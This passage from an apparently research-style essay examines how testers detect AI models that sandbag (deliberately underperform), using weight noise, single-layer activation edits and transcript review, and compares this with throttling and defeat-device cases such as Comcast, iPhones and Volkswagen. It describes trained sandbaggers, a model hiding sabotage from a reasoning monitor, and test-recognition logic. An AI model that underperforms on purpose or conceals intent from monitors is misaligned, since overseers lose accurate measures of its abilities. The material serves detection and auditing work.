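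The success rate could also be lower against a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, because it might perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained, then go back to sandbagging on other tasks. Both of the game's sandbaggers were directly trained to sandbag, starting from the same Llama model, and only one blue team examined them. The results show how these methods can fail, but there are too few to give reliable detection rates.

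### Adding noise to the weights

The noise-injection method of Tice and colleagues needs no correct answers to train on. The tester adds random numbers to the model's weights,

W′ = W + σN

where N is random noise and σ sets its size, and measures accuracy as σ increases. An honest model should only get worse. A sandbagging model depends both on its knowledge and on whatever suppresses that knowledge. If the suppression is more fragile, moderate noise will disrupt it first, and accuracy will rise before it falls.

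Tice and colleagues found that adding noise raised multiple-choice test scores in models of several designs and sizes that they had prompted or trained to sandbag. Noise also restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in one setting where it had underperformed without being told to.

An honest model's accuracy may fall abruptly as noise is added. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, added increasing noise to an ordinary Qwen model that answered about 90% of reasoning questions correctly. Its accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, then collapsed. If noise stops a model from suppressing correct answers only just before it disrupts the model's other abilities, a tester who tries a few widely spaced noise levels could miss the rise in accuracy.

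A rise in score can also be misleading if the model starts below chance. If a sandbagging model gets 10% on a test with four options per question, adding enough noise to destroy the model's abilities would raise its score to 25%, because it would then be guessing. The original 10% suggests that the model was avoiding right answers, but the increase adds no evidence of hidden ability unless the score goes above 25%.

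The method was much weaker on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried a variant of it after the game and calculated an improvement ratio:

ξ = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

In models that had merely been told to sandbag, ξ was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.094 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. The difference was significant (p = 0.018), but results within each group varied by more than the gap between the two averages. Cedar's ξ reached 1.25 on two tasks, but noise sometimes also helped Cedar when the password had already unlocked it.

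Even an honest model will tend to show some improvement, because the ratio uses the best of several scores. Suppose an honest model has a true accuracy of 50%, which mild noise does not change, and the tester measures its accuracy at ten noise levels with a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average nearly 58%, which gives a ratio of about 1.15. The tester can avoid this bias by using one half of the questions to choose the noise level and the other half to measure the improvement.

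### Changing one layer

Random noise disturbs the whole model, whereas Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, changed a single number at one layer. They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that they had made to sandbag on easy science questions. For each one, they found a direction, v, in the same way as for a steering vector, by comparing its internal activity on 40 questions when it answered honestly and when it was sandbagging. They then let the model sandbag and reset its activity along that direction to the honest value, t:

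h′ = h + (t − h · v)v

Resetting the model's internal activity worked in 28 of 33 runs on models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. The proposed explanation is that early layers record a decision to sandbag and a later layer uses it to choose the answer. Resetting the activity too early would let the next layers record the decision again, and resetting it too late would come after the model had chosen its answer.

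In a fourth group of models, further training had altered the activity across many layers whenever the password was absent, and the edit failed at every layer. Tan and colleagues restored those models' performance by inserting stored internal activity that a password had produced earlier. The password's exact wording mattered little. However, both methods copy something from the model's honest state, so an auditor must first know or guess what makes the model answer honestly. The methods are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for screening an unfamiliar model.

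### How a developer checks its own model

Developers have the most access to their models, but they don't necessarily use the most intrusive tests. For the system card of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic checked for sandbagging mainly by reading what the model wrote. It collected 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: 1,700 on biology, 500 on cybersecurity and 240 on AI research. The biology tests used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse, so that ordinary refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

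An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then reviewed the nine that scored above a low threshold. In six, the helpful-only model had considered refusing but decided to make a full effort. In another, it had declined to use a trick that would have unfairly improved its result. In the other two, which were more worrying, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening meant to catch dangerous orders, and it wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't try too hard to evade the screening.

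Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging. It said the helpful-only model's hesitation made the biology results somewhat less certain but probably hadn't affected them much, partly because the work didn't seem materially worse. None of the tests in the sample was critical to Anthropic's decisions about safeguards.

This check could catch a model that writes down its intention to underperform, as the helpful-only model did in those two transcripts. It would probably miss a model like Cedar, which gave no sign of sandbagging in its text. Anthropic's other experiments suggest that a model can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded in a test where it had to carry out sabotage without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. Its success rate rose to 9.2% when Anthropic added a prompt that left no room in the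 reasoning to discuss the sabotage.

Anthropic also suppressed three directions in the model's internal activity associated with awareness of being tested, to see whether the model would behave worse when it was less aware of the test. Suppressing one of them clearly reduced the model's remarks about being tested and increased its misbehaviour. The same technique would be a more direct check for sandbagging if it were applied to capability tests, because a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test should score higher once that recognition is weaker. Anthropic reports no such experiment in its section on sandbagging.

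### The weights and the public service

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so probing, adding noise or fine-tuning would give the same results for both. These tests would reveal nothing about the classifiers that sent Fable 5's users to an older model, or about the hidden safeguard Fable 5 had at launch.

Evaluators sometimes remove such safeguards on purpose. In one test of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to see what the models could do without them, and noted that the public doesn't get the unfiltered models. This makes sense for measuring danger, but it removes software that an investigation of the service would need to examine.

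Even a change that acts inside the model may not be in the weights an auditor receives. Gan and colleagues trained a low-rank add-on that lowered a model's scores, and scaled it by an adjustable number, α. When they targeted 80% or 60% of the model's normal score on reasoning questions, the result was within about 2 points of the target on average. Setting α to zero restored the original model exactly. If a provider loaded such an add-on only for certain requests and gave the auditor only the original weights, no test on those weights could detect the impairment.

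Access to the weights can still help an auditor investigate the service, because it lets the auditor run an independent copy of a closed model, which outsiders can't do. The auditor could send the same prompts to this copy and, through an ordinary customer account, to the endpoint, then test whether the answers differ by more than legitimate settings would explain. If the copy does well on a topic where the endpoint does badly, the model has the ability, and the cause probably lies in how the provider serves it. To find out whether that cause is a bug or a policy, the auditor would need the system prompts, classifiers, add-ons and routing rules that were active when the endpoint answered.

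## How throttling was detected in networks, phones, cars and social media

Customers or researchers have suspected internet providers, phone makers, carmakers and a social network of secretly limiting what people got. Like outsiders testing AI models, they could measure the results but not inspect the software behind them. In several of these cases, the software or the company's internal documents later became public, so we can compare what the measurements suggested with what actually happened.

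### Comcast and BitTorrent

In 2007, some customers of Comcast, a large American cable company, had trouble uploading files with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file. A fault in the program, a home firewall or a busy network could have caused this, and Comcast at first denied blocking anything.

That October, the Associated Press used BitTorrent to send a copy of the King James Bible between computers it controlled. Two of three transfers failed, and the third started only after ten minutes. The best evidence came from the packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. Each computer received a packet that appeared to come from the other and carried an instruction to end the connection, but neither had sent one. Equipment in Comcast's network had forged them. Congestion could not have caused this, because it only delays or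 loses packets.

Comcast then said it was delaying some uploads to manage congestion. In August 2008, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, found that Comcast had interfered with BitTorrent even when its network wasn't congested. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop and to disclose its practices, but did not fine the company. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC had not shown that it had the authority to issue it, but the court did not overturn the findings about Comcast's conduct.

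### Glasnost's matched flows

An internet provider that slows BitTorrent without blocking it leaves no forged packets as evidence. In March 2008, researchers at MPI-SWS, a German computer science institute, put a free test online that could detect slowing as well as blocking. The test, described in *Glasnost* by Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues, sends two flows of data between a user's computer and a test server. One imitates BitTorrent. The other has packets of the same size in the same order but contains random bytes in place of BitTorrent's messages. If the provider slows traffic whose contents it recognises as BitTorrent, only the first flow will slow down.

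Other traffic on the line also affects speed. In one case, two identical flows sent one after the other differed in speed by a factor of three. Sending them at the same time was even worse, because they competed with each other. The researchers alternated the two types, sending each five times for a minute. Other traffic can only slow a flow, so they treated the fastest run of each type as the best estimate of what the connection could do. They discarded tests where the median run was more than 20% slower than the fastest. In the remaining tests, they reported a difference if the two types' fastest runs were more than 20% apart.

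On 302 tests from providers known to treat all traffic alike, this rule gave a false alarm less than 0.6% of the time. Eliminating false alarms would have required a threshold of 40%, which would have missed more real slowing. Dischinger and colleagues were cautious because widely publicised studies had accused providers of practices they had never used.

The full test took 20 minutes, and only 40% of users stayed to the end. More than 80% finished a six-minute version, but it had fewer runs and a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Raising the threshold to 50% cut that rate to 0.7%, but the short test could then reliably detect only severe slowing.

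By September 2009, nearly 369,000 people had used Glasnost to test whether their internet provider treated BitTorrent traffic differently, and roughly 10% of the tests were positive. If 0.7% of unaffected users got a false alarm, about 6% of the positive results were wrong. But people who already suspected their provider were more likely to run the test, so 10% is not an estimate of the rate among all internet users.

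Congestion could not easily explain a difference between two matched flows, but a provider could still say it slowed BitTorrent to relieve congestion. Comparing quiet and busy hours helps test that claim. Of 30 providers with enough data, slightly more than half treated BitTorrent differently between 5 and 9 a.m. as well as in the busy evening hours.

Kabel Deutschland, a German cable company, had a known policy of slowing file-sharing between 6 p.m. and midnight. Glasnost detected this, but it also found an effect the company had not announced. Web, email and remote-login traffic slowed down if it used a port number associated with file-sharing. (A port number is a label that helps a computer direct incoming data to the right program.) Dischinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had left this side effect out of its policy or had set up its equipment wrongly.

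### How Wehe works

Glasnost ran on Java applets, an outdated browser technology, and MPI-SWS withdrew it in February 2017. Its closest successor is Wehe, a phone app that a team led by Northeastern University developed. According to the Internet Society, people have run more than two million Wehe tests since 2017. A test has four steps:

1. The researchers record the traffic of a real app, such as a video service, in advance.
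2. The user's phone and a Wehe server replay the recording. It still contains the text that identifies the service, so the provider's equipment should treat it like the real app.
3. They replay it again with every bit inverted, so that each 0 becomes a 1 and each 1 becomes a 0. The amount of data stays the same, but the identifying text is now gibberish.
4. The app compares the speeds measured during the two replays. If they differ, it repeats the pair to check that the difference wasn't a passing disturbance.

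*Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection* (2021) explains that the disguise works because equipment that sorts traffic by inspecting packets can't recognise the inverted version, so any rule aimed at the app shouldn't affect that version.

Wehe compares the whole range of speeds in each replay, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any speed x, F₁(x) is the share of measurements from the original replay at or below x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the disguised replay. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

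D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose a provider limits a video service to 1.5 megabits per second, and 95% of the measurements from the original replay are at or below 1.6 megabits per second, compared with 5% from the disguised replay. D is then at least 0.90. With 100 independent measurements from each replay, D would exceed about 0.19 by chance only 5% of the time. But speeds measured moments apart are not fully independent, so a single test can give false alarms more often than that.

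*A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) combined results from many users. Using 1,045,413 measurements collected over a year, it identified 30 networks in seven countries where providers treated some apps differently. In Northeastern University's early report on the project, *New research shows that, post net neutrality, internet providers are slowing down* (2018), team leader David Choffnes said that nearly every US mobile provider was throttling. The providers typically held the affected traffic to a fixed speed, in some cases about 1.5 megabits per second. A setting in the provider's equipment would hold thousands of phones to the same speed, but congestion would not, because it varies by place and hour.

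Wehe can miss throttling too. A limit of 1.5 megabits per second won't slow a recorded video that never needs more than 1, a weakness that *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection* examines. Some providers also delay throttling, so a short replay may end before the limit takes effect. According to Wehe's site, Wehe copies another app's traffic without running that app, so a positive result is direct evidence only about the copy.

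### Finding which network is responsible

Data from a distant server may cross several companies' networks before it reaches a phone, and any of those companies could be slowing it. Dischinger and colleagues assumed that the customer's own provider was responsible, because such providers were known to slow traffic more often than the other companies, but they couldn't confirm this with Glasnost.

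In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, working with members of the Wehe team, published WeHeY, an extension that looks for direct evidence of where throttling happens. It sends replays to the phone from two servers at the same time, using servers whose routes meet only inside the customer's provider. If one device on the shared part of the route is throttling both replays, they should tend to lose packets at the same moments. If the cause is on one of the separate parts, the losses should be unrelated.

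Internet senders slow down when they lose packets and then speed up again. The two servers do this independently, which weakens the correlation that the method is designed to detect. WeHeY has to allow for this before it can attribute the slowing to the provider.

### Slower iPhones

Geekbench is a program that measures processor speed. In September 2017, users told its makers that their iPhones had become slow, but the makers couldn't reproduce the problem or find an obvious cause, according to *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, a presentation by the company's founder (Poole, 2018). In December, a Reddit user reported that replacing the battery had restored full speed. This was puzzling because a worn battery holds less charge but shouldn't slow the processor.

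Geekbench (2017) responded by plotting about 120,000 scores that users had uploaded from two iPhone models. For the iPhone 6s running iOS 10.2.0, the scores formed a single peak around the average. Under the next version, 10.2.1, the large peak remained in the same place, but four smaller ones appeared at lower scores. The iPhone 7's scores did not begin to follow this pattern until iOS 11.2.0.

The scores changed abruptly from one software version to the next, whereas battery ageing alone, the innocent explanation, would have lowered them gradually. The separate peaks also suggested that something was switching phones between a few set speeds. Poole had excluded phones in low-power mode, which slows them openly. He concluded that Apple had added a limit that took effect once a battery had deteriorated past a certain point.

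An average would have hidden most of this. If 15% of phones lost 40% of their speed and the rest lost none, the average would fall by 6%, as if every phone had become slightly slower. The positions of the peaks are more informative than their sizes, because people with slow phones had more reason to run a speed test.

Apple confirmed the limit within days. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Apple says it slows older iPhones to save their battery life* (2017), it said that worn batteries sometimes couldn't supply enough current during peaks in demand, which made phones shut down, and that the software smoothed out those peaks. Apple had already said that iOS 10.2.1 reduced shutdowns by 80% on the iPhone 6s and 70% on the iPhone 6, as 9to5Mac reported, but it had not told customers that the fix could slow their phones.

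The limit was deliberate, as the scores had indicated, but no one could tell its purpose from the scores alone. Many owners believed that Apple wanted to push them into buying new phones. Apple denied this, and its account fits the fact that a new battery restored full speed. Poole noted that the secrecy could have the same effect anyway, since someone who didn't know about the limit might replace the phone instead of the battery.

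France's consumer protection authority fined Apple €25 million in 2020 for failing to tell customers that software updates could slow older iPhones. The same year, Apple agreed to pay $113 million to settle with a group of US states and up to $500 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing.

### Samsung and the renamed benchmark

In early 2022, owners of Samsung Galaxy phones discovered that a preinstalled program, Game Optimizing Service, was limiting the performance of a long list of apps, which did not include popular benchmark programs. A slow game alone was weak evidence of such a limit, because demanding games heat up a phone and almost any phone slows down when hot.

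To detect throttling in phones, testers changed a benchmark program's package name, the label by which Android identifies an app, to that of the game *Genshin Impact*. In one widely reported test, the program's score fell by more than half. It was still doing exactly the same calculations, so the phone was responding to the name, not to heat. The paired prompts used to test AI models are rarely as well matched as these two copies of the program.

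Samsung said the service was meant to prevent overheating. It apologised and released an update that let users turn the limit off. Geekbench removed four generations of Galaxy S phones from its performance charts because their benchmark scores no longer showed how fast the phones ran other apps.

### Volkswagen on the road

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating without looking for it. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the research team, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It commissioned West Virginia University to test diesels sold in the United States, where the rules were stricter. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

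Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They compared the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, with the legal limit. Their report didn't name the manufacturers, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

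| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below it, except about 10 times on mountain roads | Not tested in this study |

On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as it did in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had already ruled out several innocent explanations. A scan of each car's computer found no fault codes, and none of the cars had been driven far enough for its emissions equipment to wear out. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the road tests began with the engine warm and the laboratory test included a cold start, so emissions should have been lower on the road. The researchers also checked the portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments.

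Hills and heavy traffic raise emissions, but car C exceeded the limit only in the mountains, which showed that a diesel could comply in normal driving. Car B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on, so its equipment could work outside a laboratory. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

The California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen for an explanation. For more than 18 months, employees blamed innocent mechanical and technical problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In December 2014, the company announced a voluntary recall that was supposed to fix the problem. It admitted the truth on September 3, 2015, after the regulators made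 clear they wouldn't approve its next diesel models without an adequate explanation.

Later that month, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* alleged that about 482,000 cars contained a defeat device, which is software or equipment that makes emissions controls less effective in normal driving. These cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

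### What the car's software contained

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later worked out how the software recognised a test. They studied firmware, the built-in software that controls an engine, along with technical documents that car enthusiasts traded online.

Official emissions tests take place on rollers, and the driver follows a published schedule of speeds. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. When a Volkswagen started, its software checked whether temperatures and air pressure were consistent with a test. It then tracked the distance driven over time and compared this with up to seven stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. As long as the car stayed within at least one profile, the software kept the cleaner settings. Once the car left all of them, the software could switch to settings that produced more NOx. Any mistakes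 would therefore tend to keep the cleaner settings on during ordinary driving, which no regulator would notice, rather than turn them off during a test.

Contag and colleagues built a program to search for this logic and found it in 406 of 926 firmware files spanning eight years. They confirmed that in at least 247 of the 406, the logic changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, one of the main ways to reduce NOx. Four files, apparently from December 2014, also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to do on rollers. California had already begun investigating by then. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen told regulators that the update containing the steering check would improve durability and emissions.

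A bug is very unlikely to reproduce the schedules of several official tests, so the code is much stronger evidence of intent than the road measurements. But it doesn't identify who made the decision, because Bosch, a parts supplier, wrote the software and carmakers adjusted its settings for each model. The criminal investigation produced evidence about the people involved. The charging documents describe a meeting at which a manager approved the project knowing that the cars could pass only by cheating, and later efforts to hide the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty on March 10, 2017, to charges that included obstruction of justice for destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* and its earlier announcement. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and agreed to another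 $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

A car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without its maker having hidden anything. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models. About 90% met the limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road, by a factor of more than six on average. According to an article from the University of Michigan, these carmakers claimed that the law allowed their devices and hadn't concealed them. The rules do have exceptions, for instance to protect an engine from damage.

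Contag and colleagues also found a simpler mechanism in the Fiat 500X. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, slightly longer than many official tests, the software began cleaning part of the exhaust system less often. The technical documents labelled one set of rules "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". These labels are stronger evidence of intent than the timer alone, which could conceivably have an innocent purpose. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test.

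### Twitter's random bug

Shadow banning means making a user's posts harder to find without telling them. In July 2018, Twitter denied doing this and said bugs had caused some of the restrictions people had noticed. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested whether bugs were a plausible explanation.

In April 2020, researchers checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three kinds of restriction. Twitter might leave an account out of its search suggestions, leave it out of search results, or replace its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable. In the main sample, which started from randomly chosen accounts, 2.34% of profiles had at least one restriction.

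Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that a bug would strike accounts at random, each with the same probability. If so, a restricted account's contacts should be no more likely than anyone else to have restrictions. The researchers took each starting account together with people it had replied to or retweeted, those people's contacts, and so on for up to three steps. In a group of n accounts, the probability of finding exactly k restricted ones would be

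P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.0234ᵏ × 0.9766ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) again counts the possible choices of k out of n. One group had 703 accounts. The formula predicts about 16 restricted ones, give or take 4, but the researchers found 319. The probability of that happening by chance is around 10⁻³¹⁵. Other large groups had far fewer restricted accounts than expected. Overall, accounts with a restricted contact were nearly four times as likely as average to be restricted themselves.

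The researchers then tried a model from the study of epidemics. It restricts 1.5% of accounts at random, and each of these passes the restriction on to each of its contacts with a probability of about 9.6%. This produces roughly the same total number of restrictions as the random-bug model but concentrates them in clusters. It fitted the data much better: more than five times as many results were very improbable under the random-bug model as under this one. The better fit isn't evidence that restrictions literally spread from person to person, because clusters would also form if Twitter restricted a certain kind of behaviour and people who behaved that way tended to talk to each other.

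The study convincingly rules out a bug that is equally likely to affect every account, but many bugs affect some accounts more than others. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, for example, affected some customers repeatedly and others not at all. Twitter said in 2018 that its search suggestions had hidden some politicians by mistake because they took account of how other people interacted with an account. Such a fault would also produce clusters.

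Two other findings suggest that the restrictions followed some rule. A program using only profile data, such as the number of tweets and accounts followed, could tell restricted accounts from unrestricted ones 80.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The restrictions seemed to come in degrees, since every account with hidden tweets was also missing from search results. But a badly designed spam filter could produce the same pattern as a deliberate policy.

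In December 2022, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, journalists published screenshots from its internal systems showing that staff could attach labels such as "Search Blacklist" and "Do Not Amplify" to individual accounts. This established that Twitter had deliberately limited some users' visibility without telling them, but it didn't explain the restrictions in the 2020 data. Twitter's denial may also have been literally true, because in 2018 it had defined shadow banning only as hiding posts from everyone except their author.

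### Using these methods on AI services

A tester can disguise network traffic without changing the network's task, because a network carries inverted bits as easily as the originals. A language model's answer depends on what its prompt says, so any disguise that hides the topic from a classifier may also change the task. Encoding a question in a simple cipher might get it past a filter, but the model would then have to decode it, and the extra work could make its answer worse. The renamed benchmark used on Samsung phones has a closer equivalent for language models, which is to use paired prompts.

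Popular AI benchmarks are public, as the official driving schedules were, so a provider could recognise their questions and answer them with full effort. The equivalent of a road test is to send new, unpublished tasks from an ordinary customer account. If a model does well on a public benchmark but badly on new tasks of similar difficulty, the provider may be giving the benchmark special treatment, or the model may have seen the answers in training. Investigators have to rule out the second, innocent explanation, which didn't apply to Volkswagen because its cars couldn't learn a test by accident.

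Plotting each customer's results separately, as Geekbench did, could reveal a group of accounts that get worse answers, but it would take far more data. Suppose most accounts get a service that passes 80% of tasks on average, but some get a weakened one that passes 70%. If each account runs 50 tasks, chance alone spreads the scores in each group by about 6 points on either side of the average, and the two groups overlap too much to look separate. With 500 tasks per account, the spread shrinks to about 2 points, and a second peak should become visible if the second group is large enough.

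Pooling results also requires everyone to run the same test. Wehe's users all replay the same recordings, whereas people who complain about an AI model have usually given it different work. Their results would be comparable if many customers ran a shared set of tasks from their own accounts. Shared tasks could also help locate a problem, since an AI request may pass through a coding tool and a reseller before it reaches the developer. If the same tasks go badly through one reseller and well through another, the developer's model is probably not the cause.

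The car researchers had a legal limit to compare their measurements with, and Geekbench calibrates its scores against a standard computer. Language model customers are usually not promised a pass rate, and many questions have no single correct answer. Without a specification, it is hard to show that a service is too weak in absolute terms. Testing for unequal treatment, as Glasnost and Wehe do, is easier because the tester only has to compare two customers or two topics on tasks that a program can check.

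Measurements made it harder for companies to keep denying that anything was wrong, though they did not settle the motive in any of these cases. Apple explained itself soon after Geekbench published its charts, while Volkswagen held out until regulators threatened its sales. Volkswagen had distributed its software in every car, so years later researchers could still examine files from 2009. Users of an AI service cannot do the same, because the provider keeps its classifiers and routing rules on its own servers. If it applies a rule for a week and then deletes it, the only evidence left may be the answers customers happened to save and whatever records the provider kept.

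## From a measured difference to a finding of intent

A small p-value is evidence that a drop in quality isn't due to chance, but either a bug or a hidden policy could cause the drop. To decide between them, a tester needs evidence that would be more likely under one explanation than the other.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives the effect of such evidence, E, on the odds:

P(policy | E) / P(fault | E) = [P(policy) / P(fault)] × [P(E | policy) / P(E | fault)]

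The first bracket is the prior odds, which compare how likely a policy and a fault were before the tester considered E. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often each would produce E.

To take an example with invented numbers, imagine 1,000 confirmed drops in quality at AI services, of which hidden policies caused 100 and faults caused 900. The prior odds of a policy are 1 to 9. The tester has checked 50 subjects and found that only patent law got worse. Policies usually have a target, so suppose 60% of them would affect a single subject. Faults seldom depend on the subject, so suppose only 5% of them would. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, and the new odds are

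1/9 × 12 ≈ 1.33

which is a 57% probability of a policy. Counting cases gives the same answer, since 60 of the 100 policies and 45 of the 900 faults would look like this, and 60 is 57% of 105.

Evidence that is 12 times as likely under a policy as without one can still leave the odds almost even. Someone who started out thinking that policies caused one in 100 such drops would now put the probability of a policy at 11%, while someone who started at even odds would put it at 92%. People can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about intent. The Fable 5 system card probably raised many people's prior odds, because it showed that a leading company had been willing to degrade answers covertly.

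The likelihood ratio can also be wrong. If questions about patent law tend to include long documents, a bug that cuts off long prompts could easily look like a policy on patents. If the chance of a single-subject drop under a fault were 30% instead of 5%, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability of a policy to 18%.

### How much different clues are worth

A difference confined to one topic or group is often the best behavioural clue to intent, because server software usually processes a question about patents in the same way as one about cooking. Safety filters are an exception because they respond to topics, and their mistakes tend to fall near the topics a provider means to restrict. Fable 5's filter, for example, diverted ordinary questions about cancer. The provider intended to have a filter but may not have intended to catch those users. Differences between individual customers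 are weaker evidence than differences between topics, since the routing bug of August 2025 affected some customers repeatedly and missed others.

A sudden drop in quality does little to distinguish a policy from a bug, because software updates can introduce either. It mainly counts against gradual causes, such as users' rising expectations. A sudden recovery after bad publicity is also ambiguous, because the company may be withdrawing a policy or fixing a bug it has just heard about. A repeating pattern is more useful. If quality fell at exactly 6 p.m. every day, on quiet days as well as busy ones, a schedule would explain it better than heavy traffic would.

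Checking whether a drop in performance appears on all the provider's servers helps to locate its cause. A fault in a few machines should affect only some requests, while a drop on every server suggests a shared rule or bug. If an independent copy of the weights shows the drop too, a server bug or routing rule can't explain it, and the tester has to examine the model's training.

Almost any drop in quality fits some motive, since worse answers are usually cheaper to produce. A motive is much stronger evidence if it lets the tester name the affected topic in advance. In the patent example, suppose the tester had predicted a drop in patent law because the provider was being sued over patents. If a single-subject fault is equally likely to hit any of the 50 subjects, the probability that a fault would produce this result is 0.05/50 = 0.001. If half of single-subject policies would target patents,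 the probability under a policy is 0.30. The ratio is then 300, and the probability of a policy rises to 97%. Also raising the prior odds because of the lawsuit would count it twice.

Each innocent cause the tester controls for makes the remaining drop harder to explain as a fault. In the patent example, the tester could rerun the test with short questions. If the drop remained, the truncation bug would no longer be a good explanation. But controls only deal with causes someone has thought of, and no tester can list every possible bug.

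The likelihood ratios of several clues can be multiplied together only if the clues are independent under each explanation. A drop on patent law and a drop on trademark law are nearly the same clue, because whatever caused one would probably cause the other. If each has a ratio of 12, multiplying them to get 144 would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Provider, training or model

Comparing only a policy with a server fault leaves out two other explanations. Training can have effects that nobody planned, and a model can underperform as part of its own strategy. If testers ignore these, a policy may look likely only because a server fault is a poor explanation.

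DeepSeek-R1 may write less secure code for groups the Chinese government disfavours, but CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had trained it to do so. CrowdStrike suggested instead that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese rules require, and that the model learned in the process to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with bad things. Those associations might then have made its code worse when the names appeared in a prompt. CrowdStrike called this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere.

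If that is right, DeepSeek intended the political training but not the insecure code. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation, but others could. A general negative association should also lower the quality of medical or legal answers for the same groups, and it should affect groups whose negative associations in the model are unrelated to China. Someone planting security holes would have no reason to make medical advice worse. CrowdStrike's high figure for the Islamic State fits a general association better than a deliberate plan, though it could also have come from partial refusals.

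The refusals are easier to attribute. CrowdStrike quotes one example in which the model's reasoning described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and included the remark that helping "might be against policies". This suggests that the model had learned a rule about the group, but it is weak evidence about who wrote the rule, because models can invent policies. The quoted reasoning also contains no plan to weaken code. To show that a model was following its own strategy, an investigator would want a stated plan, internal activity that tracks the correct answer while the model gives a wrong one, or underperformance that changes with the consequences the model expects from a high score.

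### Foreseen but not intended

A provider may also know that a decision will make answers worse without wanting that result. Suppose tests show that reducing the amount of reasoning its model does will lower accuracy on hard problems by 4 points, and the provider reduces it anyway to save money. Its policy causes the worse answers, so this is withholding, but it is less clear whether the provider intended them.

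One test of intent is whether the plan would have failed if the answers had stayed just as good. The hidden safeguard on Fable 5 would have failed, since its purpose was to make the model less useful for frontier development. A provider that cut reasoning to save money would still have saved it if accuracy hadn't changed, so it foresaw the harm but did not aim at it. If it cut reasoning only for its cheaper subscription, so that customers would pay for the better one, the worse answers would be part of the plan.

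The Model Penal Code, an influential template for criminal law in American states, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. By these categories, the provider that saw the 4-point drop in its tests acted knowingly. One that suspected a large drop and chose not to test might be reckless, while one that tested carefully and missed the problem might not be at fault. In spring 2026, Anthropic knowingly reduced Claude Code's default effort and announced the change. It also introduced a word limit that had wrongly appeared harmless in its tests.

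These cases differ in what the provider's staff knew and why they went ahead, and we can't learn either from the answers. Hiding the change is some evidence that the staff expected customers to object, but it doesn't show that they wanted the answers to be worse. Hiding it is also a separate wrong, since a company can hide a change it made for a good reason.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

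Political questions can help researchers separate policy from a lack of knowledge, because they can consider a model's behaviour alongside published rules. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations and recorded refusals, answer length, and answers that missed every key fact.

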